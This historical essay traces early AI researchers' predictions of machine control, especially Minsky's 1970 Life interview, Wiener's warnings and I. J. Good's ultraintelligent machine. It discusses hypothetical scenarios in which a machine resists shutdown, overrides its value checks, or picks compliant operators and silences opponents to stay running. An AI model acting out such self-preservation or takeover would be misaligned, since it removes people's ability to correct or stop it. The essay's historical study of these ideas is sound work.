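# Early AI researchers' predictions of machine control over human affairs, and whether they were taken seriously

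## Artificial intelligence in 1970 and earlier warnings about machine control

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do things that require intelligence when people do them. In 1970 the field was about fifteen years old. Several of its best-known researchers said, or journalists reported them as saying, that machines would soon match human beings and then surpass them. Some also expected governments to let machines run the economy and defence, and people might never regain control of those decisions. Such statements are hard to interpret because a scientist may mean them as a sober forecast, a provocation, or advertising for expensive research. People who hear such a prediction may plan for it or dismiss it. To find out what AI researchers expected, and whether anyone took them seriously, one has to start about two decades before 1970.

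### The field and its people

John McCarthy, then at Dartmouth College, coined the phrase "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a proposal for a summer workshop that he wrote with Marvin Minsky and two others. *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, by the roboticist Brooks, recounts that the proposal was ambitious but explained little. The four conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for ten researchers.

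In 1970 a few laboratories did most AI research. Minsky had co-founded the one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and McCarthy directed another at Stanford University. Nearby, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation, had built the robot Shakey, which *Life* magazine called the first electronic person in November 1970. At Carnegie-Mellon University in Pittsburgh, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon worked with Allen Newell on programs that solved problems in the way people do. The British centre was Edinburgh, where Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker and then a geneticist, led research in "machine intelligence", the usual British name for AI. ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, paid for most of the American work, and Edinburgh relied heavily on funding from Britain's Science Research Council.

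I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, wrote about intelligent machines but didn't run a laboratory that built them. Edward Fredkin had made a fortune in the computer business before becoming a professor at MIT. Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, had written the conversation program ELIZA and later became the field's best-known internal critic.

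Their programs had modest abilities. Cameras and mechanical arms were expensive and hard to connect to a computer, so, as Brooks explains, researchers chose problems that needed little sensing: games, theorem proving, arithmetic puzzles in typed English, and a "blocks world" of simple solids that a program could plan to pick up and stack. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a survey for *Fortune* magazine, lists what programs could do at the time. Arthur Samuel of IBM had a checkers program that consistently beat him. No chess program played much better than an advanced novice. A program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw had found proofs for theorems in Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, at least one of them shorter than the original, and another program, BASEBALL, answered typed questions about American League teams.

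Six years later chess programs had entered amateur tournaments, and Shakey could plan a route between rooms and push a box to a chosen spot. These were real advances on a small scale. Burck quotes John Kelly of Bell Laboratories and Oliver Selfridge of MIT comparing themselves to pioneers at the edge of a continent who had "tested our axes on twigs" and did not know how wide it was.

### Outclassing, delegation and takeover

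People who wrote about machine control in these years often conflated three claims that rest on different evidence. *Outclassing* means that machines become better than people at most or all intellectual work. *Delegation* means that people choose, step by step, to let machines make grave decisions, such as how to set a national budget or whether to go to war. *Takeover* means that machines keep control when people want it back.

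Laboratory progress bears directly on outclassing but much less on delegation, which is a forecast about politicians, generals and managers. They might refuse to trust a brilliant machine, or they might give a great deal of control to a stupid one. Takeover also requires either a machine that resists correction or a society that can no longer run without the machine.

Burck saw part of this in 1964, when he distinguished two fears about computers. One was that they would push people into a humiliating, inferior role, and the other was that their neat answers would tempt people to give up moral and social decisions. He thought the second danger would be academic if the first came true, since a machine with better brainpower would also have better judgment. That inference seems too quick, because a machine may reason better than its owners and still work towards something they do not want.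 For the second fear he drew on David L. Johnson and Arthur L. Kobler, who had warned in *Science* that military computers might react so fast that the officers nominally in charge would have no time to judge. Burck replied that they argued from supposition rather than experience, and that any company that surrendered its judgment to a computer would lose out to smarter competitors. Competition could also encourage such delegation, if the firms or states that delegated most turned out to win.

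### Turing's remark and Simon's forecasts

The idea that machines might rule long predates computers. The blogger lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to an 1863 article in which the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would hold "the real supremacy over the world" and recommended destroying them all.

Turing, who had laid the theoretical foundations of the computer, took up the idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He asked listeners to suppose that intelligent machines were possible. Such machines, he said, would not die, could sharpen their wits on one another, and would soon outstrip human powers. At some stage, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He did not explain how they would do so. In another BBC talk that year, he imagined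 people keeping machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments, and he put the danger, if it came at all, within the next thousand years. Scholars disagree about how much of this was irony aimed at intellectuals who feared for their position. In any case, Turing was describing a remote possibility and gave no date that a government could have planned around.

Simon, by contrast, gave dates. On 14 November 1957 he spoke at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, an association for the mathematical study of management, and he and Newell published the address as Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*. The long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) include four forecasts for the next ten years:

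- a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements.

Simon said that the world already contained "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would be able to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. In *The Shape of Automation* (1965), he predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years.

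These forecasts predicted that machines would outclass people, or something close to that, and none of them was a warning. Much of the address did concern decisions that executives make by judgment and intuition. Simon and Newell expected computers to begin to handle these, and presented this as the next advance in management. Simon evidently meant what he said, because he told Burck with three years left that he stood by the forecast. A chess expert whose recollections appear in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* had seen the articles on the chess program behind the prediction and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess". (He misremembered the speech as a presidential address of 1956, so his account may not be fully reliable.) The ten years ran out in 1967, and a computer first beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997. By 1970, anyone who wanted to dismiss a bold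 prediction about AI could cite this well-known failure.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He supplied the kind of mechanism that Turing had left out. He presented the argument in a lecture in December 1959, and *Science* published it the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960).

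Wiener argued that people may eventually be able to understand anything their machines do, but a fast machine may finish its task before they understand it, so their criticism comes too late to matter. An off switch does not solve the problem, because a person must know when to use it. Wiener compared the situation to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles are sound but he falls because he no longer receives signals from them about the position of his limbs.

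Wiener was concerned with a machine's purpose as well as its speed. If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum output, the owner may go bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production. The same fault could be far worse in war. Nobody can train a machine on real nuclear wars, so its designers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even if the country is destroyed. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine he cannot interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

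Wiener stated that the danger arises even if machines do not transcend human intelligence, and he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. His concern was that work delegated to machines could go wrong faster than anyone could correct it. He came closer to describing a takeover in a passage on slavery, where he observed that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together" and imagined clever Greek slaves managing their duller Roman masters. But most of his argument rests on the bottle factory example, which does not require a machine cleverer than its owner.

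Wiener argued that machines could slip out of their makers' full control, citing a checkers program that learned to beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of play. The programmer, Samuel, replied in *Science* that September. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote in the reply's central passage, which is reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he said, are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these".

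This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that computers have wishes, but a much weaker one to Wiener, who had opened his article by rejecting the "nothing comes out" slogan as a comfortable assumption. Samuel's concession about subsidiary intentions also weakens his argument, because the owner of the bottle factory is ruined by just such an intention, one that follows from the programmer's rules but that the programmer never foresaw.

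According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, press coverage of the exchange cast Wiener as a new and better-educated Samuel Butler, and a 1960 newspaper article featured the rebuttal from IBM. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and welcomed limited delegation, holding that justice required giving some problems to machines. Two years later he admitted to Burck one exception to his rule that humans would stay in control, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. In a short retrospective commentary, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) saw in the late Wiener "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged his fears largely unjustified. He also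 faulted Wiener's optimism of 1952, which had rested on a belief that computers would always be severely limited.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Over several years, Good linked the idea that machines would outclass humans to the idea that they would control them, more closely than anyone before him had. In an IBM research report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the result might be Utopia or "the extermination of the human race". He thought the important thing would be to give machines the aim of serving human beings.

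Good returned to the subject in a lighter mood in 1962, with *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He suggested that machines with the right motivation could offer useful political and economic advice, and would need to, in order to offset the unemployment and overpopulation they would cause. He wanted a single oracle under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one, the two would presumably connect themselves into one machine, which he called "a possible route to world government". His guess for the date was 1978. It is hard to say how seriously he meant this. The essay appeared in a collection of what its contributors called partly baked ideas, it includes the line "Oracles of the world unite!", and Good said that his expectations might be wrong. Yet he also considered whether machine intelligence might have a limit, and gave odds that it had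 none.

The full argument came in a technical series, *Advances in Computers*. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Most of what follows is a theory of how networks of neurons store memory and meaning. The argument about machines takes up a few lines and runs like this:

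1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first such machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

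The third step follows readily from the definition, but the fourth also requires the assumption that each improvement makes another possible and that difficulties do not grow faster than ability. Good said only that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen. He said more about why anyone would build the machine. The engineer B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good answered that if people could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

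Under the proviso in the last step, people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so it would have to behave well before they could control it. Good offered no method for ensuring that it would. Nor did he argue at length for his opening sentence, beyond saying that the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely and might solve problems created by "microbes and men". Taking an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, he valued the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but noted that "the sign is uncertain" because the human race might become redundant. Although the unit was whimsical, he told his readers that these matters seemed to him "very real and urgent", and he thought it more probable than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century.

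As an article on Gizmodo points out, later writers tend to quote only the middle of this passage. They leave out the opening sentence, which contains Good's hope of rescue, and the proviso, which contains his worry about control. This leaves only a prediction that machines will outclass people. Good became more worried over time, and by 1970 he was calling for an association to discuss safeguards.

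Good said little about why a country would put such a machine in charge. The British writer C. M. Cade gave a reason in 1966, in a passage that lukeprog reprints. He argued that a nation that had spent a fortune on a machine of superhuman ability would naturally use it for major policy decisions. If its leaders restricted the machine's information, they would spoil its advice, and if they did not, they would in effect surrender the country to its judgment. Countries that held back would be dominated by the others. Cade expected the process to end in a single dictatorship over the whole Earth.

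## The 1970 Life magazine interview with Marvin Minsky

Wiener had published his warning in a scientific journal and Good his in a technical series. A similar argument reached a much wider public on 20 November 1970, when *Life* magazine ran a long illustrated report on the robot Shakey by the journalist Brad Darrach. *Shaky, the first electronic person* presented the robot, whose name it spelled without the "e", as "a machine with a mind of its own". Darrach had also talked to AI researchers at MIT, where Minsky gave him a date for human-level AI and told him that people might lose control of such machines. Later writers have often quoted the date, but much less often the reasoning that came with it.

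### The argument

Minsky told Darrach that in "three to eight years", that is, between 1973 and 1978, there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". He meant a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. The machine would then begin to educate itself. Within a few months it would reach the level of a genius, and a few months later "its powers will be incalculable".

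This resembles Good's intelligence explosion, except that the machine improves by studying rather than by redesign. Later in the article, the researchers at Project MAC, the MIT computing project that housed Minsky's group, reasoned that a computer able to program a computer would soon lead to one that could design and build a far more intelligent successor, "and so on indefinitely". As evidence that computers could write programs, Darrach cited the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford, who had grown tired of reprogramming their machine for every new chemistry problem and were teaching it to program itself. After some initial success, Lederberg was convinced that the method would work in any field.

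Darrach then wrote that telephones, power grids, airlines, the mail, food distribution and government offices would already break down if someone disconnected their computers, and that doctors were starting to rely on computer diagnosis. He expected people to hand over more serious decisions in the same way. Economic planners, overwhelmed by complexity, would gradually give computers nearly complete control of the national economy and perhaps the global one. The Defense Department might have to let machines plan strategy and tactics because they would be cheaper and react faster. Diplomats would defer to computers that predicted Soviet policy by simulating the whole Soviet state, including the personalities, or the computers, in power there.

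People give up one decision after another to save money and time, so the scenario up to this point doesn't depend on machines having desires. But people have no guarantee that the machines' decisions will serve their interests. Minsky said that people would have to provide this guarantee themselves and that doing so would be hard, since they have never managed to provide it for their own decisions. Programmers could make a supercomputer test each important decision for its value to human beings, but a computer that writes its own programs could write one that overrode the test, even without malice. Inspecting the machine might not help either, because the larger computers of 1970 were already difficult to monitor and later ones might be too complex to follow.

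The step about overriding the test is the weakest, because a machine that can write such a program still needs a reason to write it. Darrach took autonomy to be part of a computer's nature. He relied on Peter Ossorio, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, who told him that every system that does one thing after another has free will, because it always has more options than it can use. By that standard a checkers program has free will, so free will in this sense doesn't show whether a machine will set aside its instructions. The article later gives a better reason. A computer that ran the economy or the nuclear defences might rate "its own efficiency above its ethical obligation", and then it could destroy the social order or the human race. Here the designers have given the machine two aims and it serves the wrong one, much as in the failure of Wiener's bottle factory.

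When asked why people couldn't just unplug the machine, Minsky replied that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy "is like cutting off its food supply". He added that the Russians were only about three years behind in AI, so a country that switched off its system would be at their mercy. Wiener had worried that the operator would not know when to use the switch, whereas Minsky described an operator who knows when but can't risk using it, partly because a rival has kept his own system running.

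Minsky ended his argument by saying that "once the computers got control, we might never get it back." He said people would survive "at their sufferance" and, with luck, the machines "might decide to keep us as pets".

### Who made which claim

Some readers attribute too many of the article's predictions to Minsky. Darrach mixed direct quotation, paraphrase and his own narration, and some of the most alarming passages don't quote anyone.

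| Claim | Who makes it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI in three to eight years, followed by rapid self-education | Minsky | Quotation |
| Self-improvement could get out of control, switching off would be ruinous, and people might never regain control | Minsky | Quotation |
| Machines will serve human interests only if people find a way to guarantee it | Minsky | Paraphrase |
| People must solve the problem of control before computers run essential systems | Minsky and Seymour Papert, his MIT colleague | Paraphrase |
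| Computers will design better computers, and so on indefinitely | "The men at Project MAC" | Paraphrase |
| Human-level AI will come, but "give us 15 years" | Unnamed AI researchers | Quotation and paraphrase |
| Such a machine could "wipe out war and poverty" | Unnamed AI researchers | Paraphrase |
| Planners will hand the economy to computers | Unnamed AI experts | Paraphrase |
| Diplomats will defer to computers | Unnamed scientists | Paraphrase |
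| The Defense Department may have to surrender military policy to machines | No speaker given | Darrach's narration |
| A computer could override its ethical instructions | No speaker given | Darrach's narration |

So the forecast that governments would delegate control to computers came from unnamed experts and the journalist. Minsky's answer about the off switch assumes a computer that defends a country or runs its economy, which suggests he found the prospect worth discussing. It doesn't show whether he expected governments to go that far, or when.

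His quoted remarks are also firmer about machines outclassing people than about machines taking control. He gave the timetable without qualification, saying that the machine will exist and will educate itself. On control, he said that people's limited minds "may not be able" to manage such mentalities, that the spiral "could" escape them, and that they "might" never get control back. His remark about pets applies only if the computers have already gained control. He and Papert believed that people would have to solve the control problem before putting computers in charge of anything essential to survival, which would be pointless advice if they thought takeover inevitable. A summary that has him predicting machine rule by 1978 combines the two claims and misstates both.

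Minsky also thought that computers could free billions of people from routine work and "rehumanize" them. Simon worried that the work ethic might crumble too fast and masses of people would "succumb to the diseases of leisure". Darrach wrote that "a number of computer scientists" feared the new machine might become a Golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend that turns on its maker. The only people he named who spoke of losing control of machines, or of conflict with them, were Minsky, Papert and Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory.

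Darrach, confused by what he had heard at MIT, went to Quillian hoping to be cheered up, because Quillian seemed one of the best-balanced men in the field. Quillian hoped that people and "these ultimate machines" could work together without conflict. If they could not, he said, people might have to choose sides, and his own loyalties would go "to intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise". He was stating his values, not making a forecast, but his answer shows that a researcher could take the possibility of conflict seriously without regarding a victory for the machines as a disaster.

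Darrach portrayed the sceptics unfavourably. He wrote that many computer scientists thought talk of computer autonomy was "cybernetic hoopla", but he described most of them as engineers preoccupied with hardware and neither named nor quoted any of them. Others doubted that circuits would ever reproduce the finer processes of the human mind but accepted that machines would become autonomous and that the social effects would be immense. He did not say how large either group was or what its reasons were. He also took Minsky's timetable to other AI researchers. Many found it "somewhat wishful", though all agreed that the machine would come. These researchers had chosen to work on AI, and he did not say how many he had asked.

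Minsky also complained that he had warned people at the Pentagon, which funded his work, "again and again" that the field was entering "very dangerous country", but that they did not seem to understand. If the quotation is accurate, it is the best sign in the interview that he meant the danger seriously, since a scientist gains little by frightening the agency that funds him. But it comes without a name, a date or a document. According to one recollection from SRI, a general who came to see Shakey asked whether the builders could mount a 36-inch blade on it, which gives some idea of the attitude Minsky may have faced.

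### Shakey in the magazine and in the laboratory

Shakey's builders left detailed accounts of what the robot could do, so Darrach's reporting can be checked against them. He describes a scientist at SRI typing an instruction to push a block off a platform. In his account, Shakey rolls down a corridor at about four miles an hour, inspects the rooms in turn, and finds the platform in the fourth. It looks at the platform for about five seconds, fetches a ramp from across the room, nudges it flush against the platform, charges up and pushes the block off. Darrach had been thinking that the robot's wheels were too small for the job, and he got gooseflesh when he decided that Shakey was thinking the same.

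The core of this scene is real. Nilsson, who helped lead the project, recounts in his history of AI (2010) that his colleague L. Stephen Coles set up such a task to test whether Shakey could reason indirectly. The robot had to work out that it first needed to push a ramp to the platform and roll up it. Coles typed the command in English, and Shakey carried it out. The task was a version of a well-known puzzle in which a monkey must move a box and climb on it to reach some bananas.

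The speed and ease of the performance are much harder to believe. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), a joint retrospective on the project, describes a test area of half a dozen rooms containing large geometric blocks, which the team had painted so that a low-resolution television camera could pick out the edges. Feigenbaum remembered the robot "slowly and laboriously" computing models of its surroundings. He guessed that it never covered one kilometre in its working life, a distance that would take less than ten minutes at four miles an hour.

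Nilsson adds that the planning program the team completed around 1970 took about two minutes to produce a typical plan of about six actions. Even in these specially prepared rooms, the robot's vision was "really quite primitive and subject to many errors", and it could mistake a shadow or a reflection for an obstacle. He quotes one of the team's own reports, which described the robot as "easily confused" and unable to accept a second problem until it had finished the first. Darrach correctly wrote that Shakey understood only about 100 words of English. People also had to use the robot's own labels for things, as in "Use BOX2 to block door DPDPCLK from room RCLK".

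Darrach's account is less reliable the further it goes beyond what he saw. He wrote that Shakey, with the right equipment and some basic instructions, could travel about the moon for months without direction from Earth, and could decide by itself to lay plank bridges over crevices. It is unclear who told him this. In the preceding sentence, the project's leaders, Charles Rosen, Nilsson and Bertram Raphael, say that the robot could do far more than he watched it do. For comparison, in 1979 the Stanford Cart, a mobile robot that the roboticist Hans Moravec rebuilt during the 1970s, took about five hours to get through a 20-metre obstacle course, and it failed some of its trials.

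Darrach's vocabulary also exaggerates the machine's abilities. He divided Shakey's programs into five "faculties", the last of which was its "ego". This was the executive program, which started and stopped the others and monitored whether a plan was working. It was clever engineering, and it did let Shakey recover when something went wrong. In one experiment the team put an unexpected obstacle in its way, and Shakey found another route to the target room. The description of this persistence as hunting came from an SRI scientist, who told Darrach that anyone who moved the platform during a run felt a prickling at the back of the neck on realising that an intelligent machine was hunting him.

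Darrach wrote that a young scientist at SRI introduced Shakey as "the first electronic person", the best-known phrase in the piece, and that he looked for a twinkle in the man's eye but found none. SRI's *Shakey the Robot* now credits the label to *Life*.

The article also contains plain mistakes. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald" and gave Minsky's age as 42, although Minsky had turned 43 in August. He reported that MIT's chess program could already beat some gifted amateurs and would "probably master the masters" in four or five years. In 1972 the SIGART Newsletter, the bulletin of the AI section of the main American computing society, rated the best chess program at about 1500 points, on a scale where masters started at 2200. Its editor wrote that chess programs still lacked the abstraction, generalisation and learning needed to play at grandmaster level. These errors do not directly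 affect the interview, but they show that Darrach exaggerated a real event he had observed and did not check every detail.

### How far to trust the quotations

Later reference works report, second-hand, that Minsky believed *Life* had misquoted him. They don't identify the sentences he rejected or give what he had said instead, so they don't show whether he objected to the timetable, the remark about pets, or the overall impression.

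As far as the record shows, the SRI team objected to the article's tone. In the retrospective by Kuipers and colleagues, Peter Hart, one of the robot's builders, remarks that Darrach "seemed to hyperventilate a bit" and cites the subtitle as his example. Hart does not dispute any quotation from Minsky or from anyone at SRI. He attributes the worry that machines might take over the world to Darrach and does not mention that Minsky had voiced it in the same article. Nilsson, in his chapter on Shakey, corrects the picture of the robot by describing what it did, without mentioning *Life*.

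In 1973 the SIGART Newsletter, a trade publication for AI researchers, reprinted an article from *Science* by Allen Hammond, who wrote that the field had outlived the "excess optimism" of its early years. He reported that many researchers thought it unfair that people still judged AI by the promises of that period. Neither he nor they blamed journalists for inventing the promises. In the same article Minsky made a far more modest case for his work than he had in *Life*, arguing that robots are worth building because they help researchers understand how intelligence might work.

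No recording settles the matter, so each quotation can only be checked against other evidence. The timetable fits poorly with what Minsky had published. *Marvin Minsky*, on the website AGIRecord, attributes to his 1967 book *Computation* the forecast that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is about thirty years, that points to the 1990s, and he would have had to bring the date forward by some two decades only three years later. The timetable also fits poorly with the rest of the *Life* article. That autumn Minsky and Papert had begun a two-year "crash attack" on machine learning, trying to get a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert complained that it took a page of instructions to tell the machine that Mary, who had a little lamb, "didn't have it for lunch". Someone working on that problem would have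 to be very optimistic to expect a machine that understood Shakespeare by 1978, let alone by 1973.

On the other side, Darrach says that he asked other people in the field about "Minsky's prophecy", and that they called the timetable wishful and offered 15 years. He therefore had the figure while he was still reporting, which makes an error in writing the article less likely, although he could have misunderstood Minsky from the start. The reaction also suggests that Minsky's colleagues did not find it hard to believe he had said this, since they objected only to the number of years and accepted that such a machine would come.

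The remarks about control are harder to dismiss as a single misheard sentence, because they occur in several separate quotations and form a connected argument about complexity, dependence and rivalry with the Soviet Union. Darrach, who thought Turing's first name was Ronald, would have had trouble inventing that argument. The remark about pets may well have been a joke, as its "if we're lucky" suggests. Darrach recorded that Minsky was smiling when he called the brain "a computer that happens to be made out of meat", and that he gave the timetable with "quiet certitude". The remark about meat has some independent support, since *Machinery of the Mind*, an account of AI researchers in the 1980s, also reports that Minsky had called the brain a "meat machine".

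Minsky knew how such talk would look in print. Three years earlier, the trade magazine *Electronics* (1967) had reported that he generally avoided the word "robot" because of its sensational associations with science fiction, and preferred to say that he was working on a "visually controlled manipulator". His caution could be a reason to doubt that he spoke to *Life* as reported, or a reason to think that he did so deliberately. The evidence is limited, but it seems most likely that the warnings are close to what he said, and that the timetable is either a careless remark or a shortened version of a more qualified one.

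Minsky's later statements show that he gave up his optimism about the field's progress, but they don't settle whether he made the forecast. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* quotes an interview in which he described the programs of the day as "collections of dumb specialists in small domains" and said that the field had not come very far towards a truly intelligent machine.

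### The quotation in later retellings

The most drastic alteration appears in American Heritage, a popular history magazine. A 2001 article there on the disappointments of AI dates Minsky's statement to 1967. It quotes the sentence about solving the problem "within a generation" and then claims he was "cocky enough to add" another: "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets."

Unless Minsky made a separate remark that nobody else has recorded, the 2001 version is the line from *Life* with almost everything changed. Its date is three years too early, probably because someone combined the line with the sentence from the 1967 book. It adds a period of ten years, which is in neither original, and drops the condition that computers must first have gained control. It also reverses the meaning, since Minsky said in 1970 that people might, with luck, survive as pets, and the 2001 version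 says they won't even be pets. These changes turn a wry remark about a danger into a boast, which suited an article about overconfident scientists.

Other retellings are closer to the original wording but keep only the forecast. The website feature *This week in The History of AI* reproduces the three-to-eight-year sentence almost exactly, though it calls Darrach's subject, the robot Shakey, "Shakey the Dog". *Intelligence is not Artificial*, an online history, lists the forecast alongside Simon's twenty-year forecast of 1965 among the exaggerations that led to the later collapse in AI funding. Both are right to call the forecast a failure, but quoting it alone makes Minsky appear only as a promoter of AI. Readers don't learn that he said in the same interview that he had been warning the Pentagon about it.

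Shakey's reputation has gone through a similar process. History-Computer, a reference site, presents the platform scene from *Life* as what the robot did whenever an operator typed such a command, and even repeats the phrase about charging up the slope. It also attributes to Rosen, Nilsson and Raphael the claim that Shakey was capable of much more "armed with the proper devices". Darrach used those words in the next sentence, the one about the moon, and did not attribute it to anybody.

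## Predictions researchers published or made on the record

Darrach could have invented the warnings in *Life* or exaggerated casual remarks. One check is what AI researchers wrote themselves in the 1970s or told interviewers who quoted them by name. These statements suggest that the date in *Life* was unusually early, but they also show that other researchers expected machines to surpass people and that some worried about who would control the machines.

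The researchers objected to Darrach's accuracy as well as his tone. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016) collects their complaints from histories of the field. (Muehlhauser is also the blogger lukeprog.) Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach at SRI, said that many direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context". He also said that the team was changing computers at the time and never demonstrated anything to Darrach, who may therefore have described the platform experiment without seeing it.

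The historian Daniel Crevier reports that Minsky "vehemently denied" the three-to-eight-year forecast when he saw it in print. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called it "made up" and said he had believed that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years". He may have remembered himself as more cautious than he was, since the earliest source Muehlhauser could find in which he endorsed that range dates from 1981. Even so, the forecast is weak evidence of what anyone expected, because Minsky rejected it as soon as he saw it.

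Pamela McCorduck interviewed leading researchers for *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of AI. Marvin Minsky told her that some people should worry about whether AI would be "a huge disaster some day" or "one of the best events in the universe".

### Good's paper of 1970

Good published his warning himself in the same year as the *Life* article. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he sorted computers into thirteen generations, the last five of which were still to come, and used their history to forecast what would come next. He expected an ultraintelligent machine "c. 1994 ± 10", that is, between 1984 and 2004.

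Good's estimate had grown longer since 1959, when, as Muehlhauser notes, he allowed 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, for a "really useful artificial brain". That gave a range from 1972 to 1989, centred on 1979. In 1970 his central date was 24 years away. The two estimates are for slightly different machines, but in 1959 he had also expected the useful brain to lead to an intelligence explosion. He probably meant his dates as forecasts, since he gave a margin of error and later moved the central date back, though the changes also show how little evidence he had.

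Good argued that even if the chance of an early ultraintelligent machine was small, the effects would be so enormous, for good or bad, that "it is not too early to entertain the possibility". He raised the subject mainly because he hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980, and he proposed an association for the purpose. Nobody is known to have started one by then. His reasoning holds if the probability is more than negligible and early discussion would do some good, but he did not argue that early discussion would do good.

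Some people had suggested being ready to switch off the machine's power. Good replied, in a passage lukeprog reprints, that the machine could start by only giving advice. It could recommend who should operate it and how well to pay them, and it could select older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Then it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", after the machine-breaking Luddites, and if necessary have them imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must therefore watch the "motivation" of machines, "just as we should with politicians".

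Unlike the operators Wiener and Minsky had imagined, Good's operators don't want to switch the machine off, because it has chosen people who wouldn't want to. The early steps in his scenario are the most persuasive, since they need no force and look like ordinary personnel decisions. The later steps require the machine to already have influence over the press, the police and the courts, and Good doesn't explain how it would get that influence. He also assumes that the machine would try to stay on. Almost any task would give it a reason to, even without a survival instinct, because it couldn't finish the task once it was switched off.

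Good also asked how bad a takeover would be. If people died out, the society of machines would continue "in a complex and interesting manner", but if machines cannot be conscious, nobody would be there to find it interesting. He gave this "zombie world" a utility of zero. He thought it would be preferable to many past human societies, whose utility was negative because most of their members lived in misery while a few lived in luxury. This compares extinction only with some of the worst of human history, and a utility of zero is an enormous loss compared with a tolerable human future.

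Good's abstract also mentions "a proposal for press-button peace", based on computerised international cooperation. The phrase reverses "push-button war", a common Cold War term for a nuclear war that someone could start from a control panel. Good doesn't say in the abstract who made the proposal or how the computers would keep the peace. The closest idea in his earlier work is the merger of American and Russian oracles he imagined in 1962. If he meant something similar in 1970, he was recommending that rival governments prevent war by delegating some of their decisions to computers, in the same paper in which he warned of takeover. But the abstract fits equally well with a more modest idea, such as computers that help governments exchange information and find terms both can accept.

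### Fredkin on machines with their own goals

In a 1977 interview with *The New York Times*, Fredkin said that a thinking machine required engineering and science, and that "we already have the engineering". He said nobody had to understand everything about people to build a machine that thinks better than they do, adding, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." He gave no date in this passage and expressed no alarm. The newspaper quoted the interview in its obituary of him, and *Remembering Ed Fredkin*, a blog post by someone who had met him as an MIT student, repeats the passage.

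Fredkin was much more worried when he talked to McCorduck. He asked her to imagine two AIs, Sam and George, side by side so that they could exchange information as fast as possible. Somebody knocks on Sam and asks what they are talking about. Before the person has finished the question, Fredkin said, Sam will probably have said more to George than all the people who have ever lived have said to each other. Sam can only answer "Things in general". Fredkin suspected that machines and people would hardly communicate unless the machines "condescend to talk to us about something that interests us".

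Taken literally, his comparison is wildly exaggerated. A machine that talked a million times faster than a person would say about five million words in the two seconds the question takes, roughly as many as a talkative person says in a year. But nobody could follow a conversation at that speed either, so his conclusion doesn't depend on the larger figure.

In *This Could Be Important*, McCorduck (2019) recalls that Fredkin also expected mature AIs to find human beings dull, and thought they might keep them as pets. This is very close to the remark *Life* attributed to Minsky. Perhaps the joke was circulating at MIT, in which case Darrach is less likely to have made it up. Or perhaps McCorduck, writing some forty years later, attributed to Fredkin a line she had read elsewhere.

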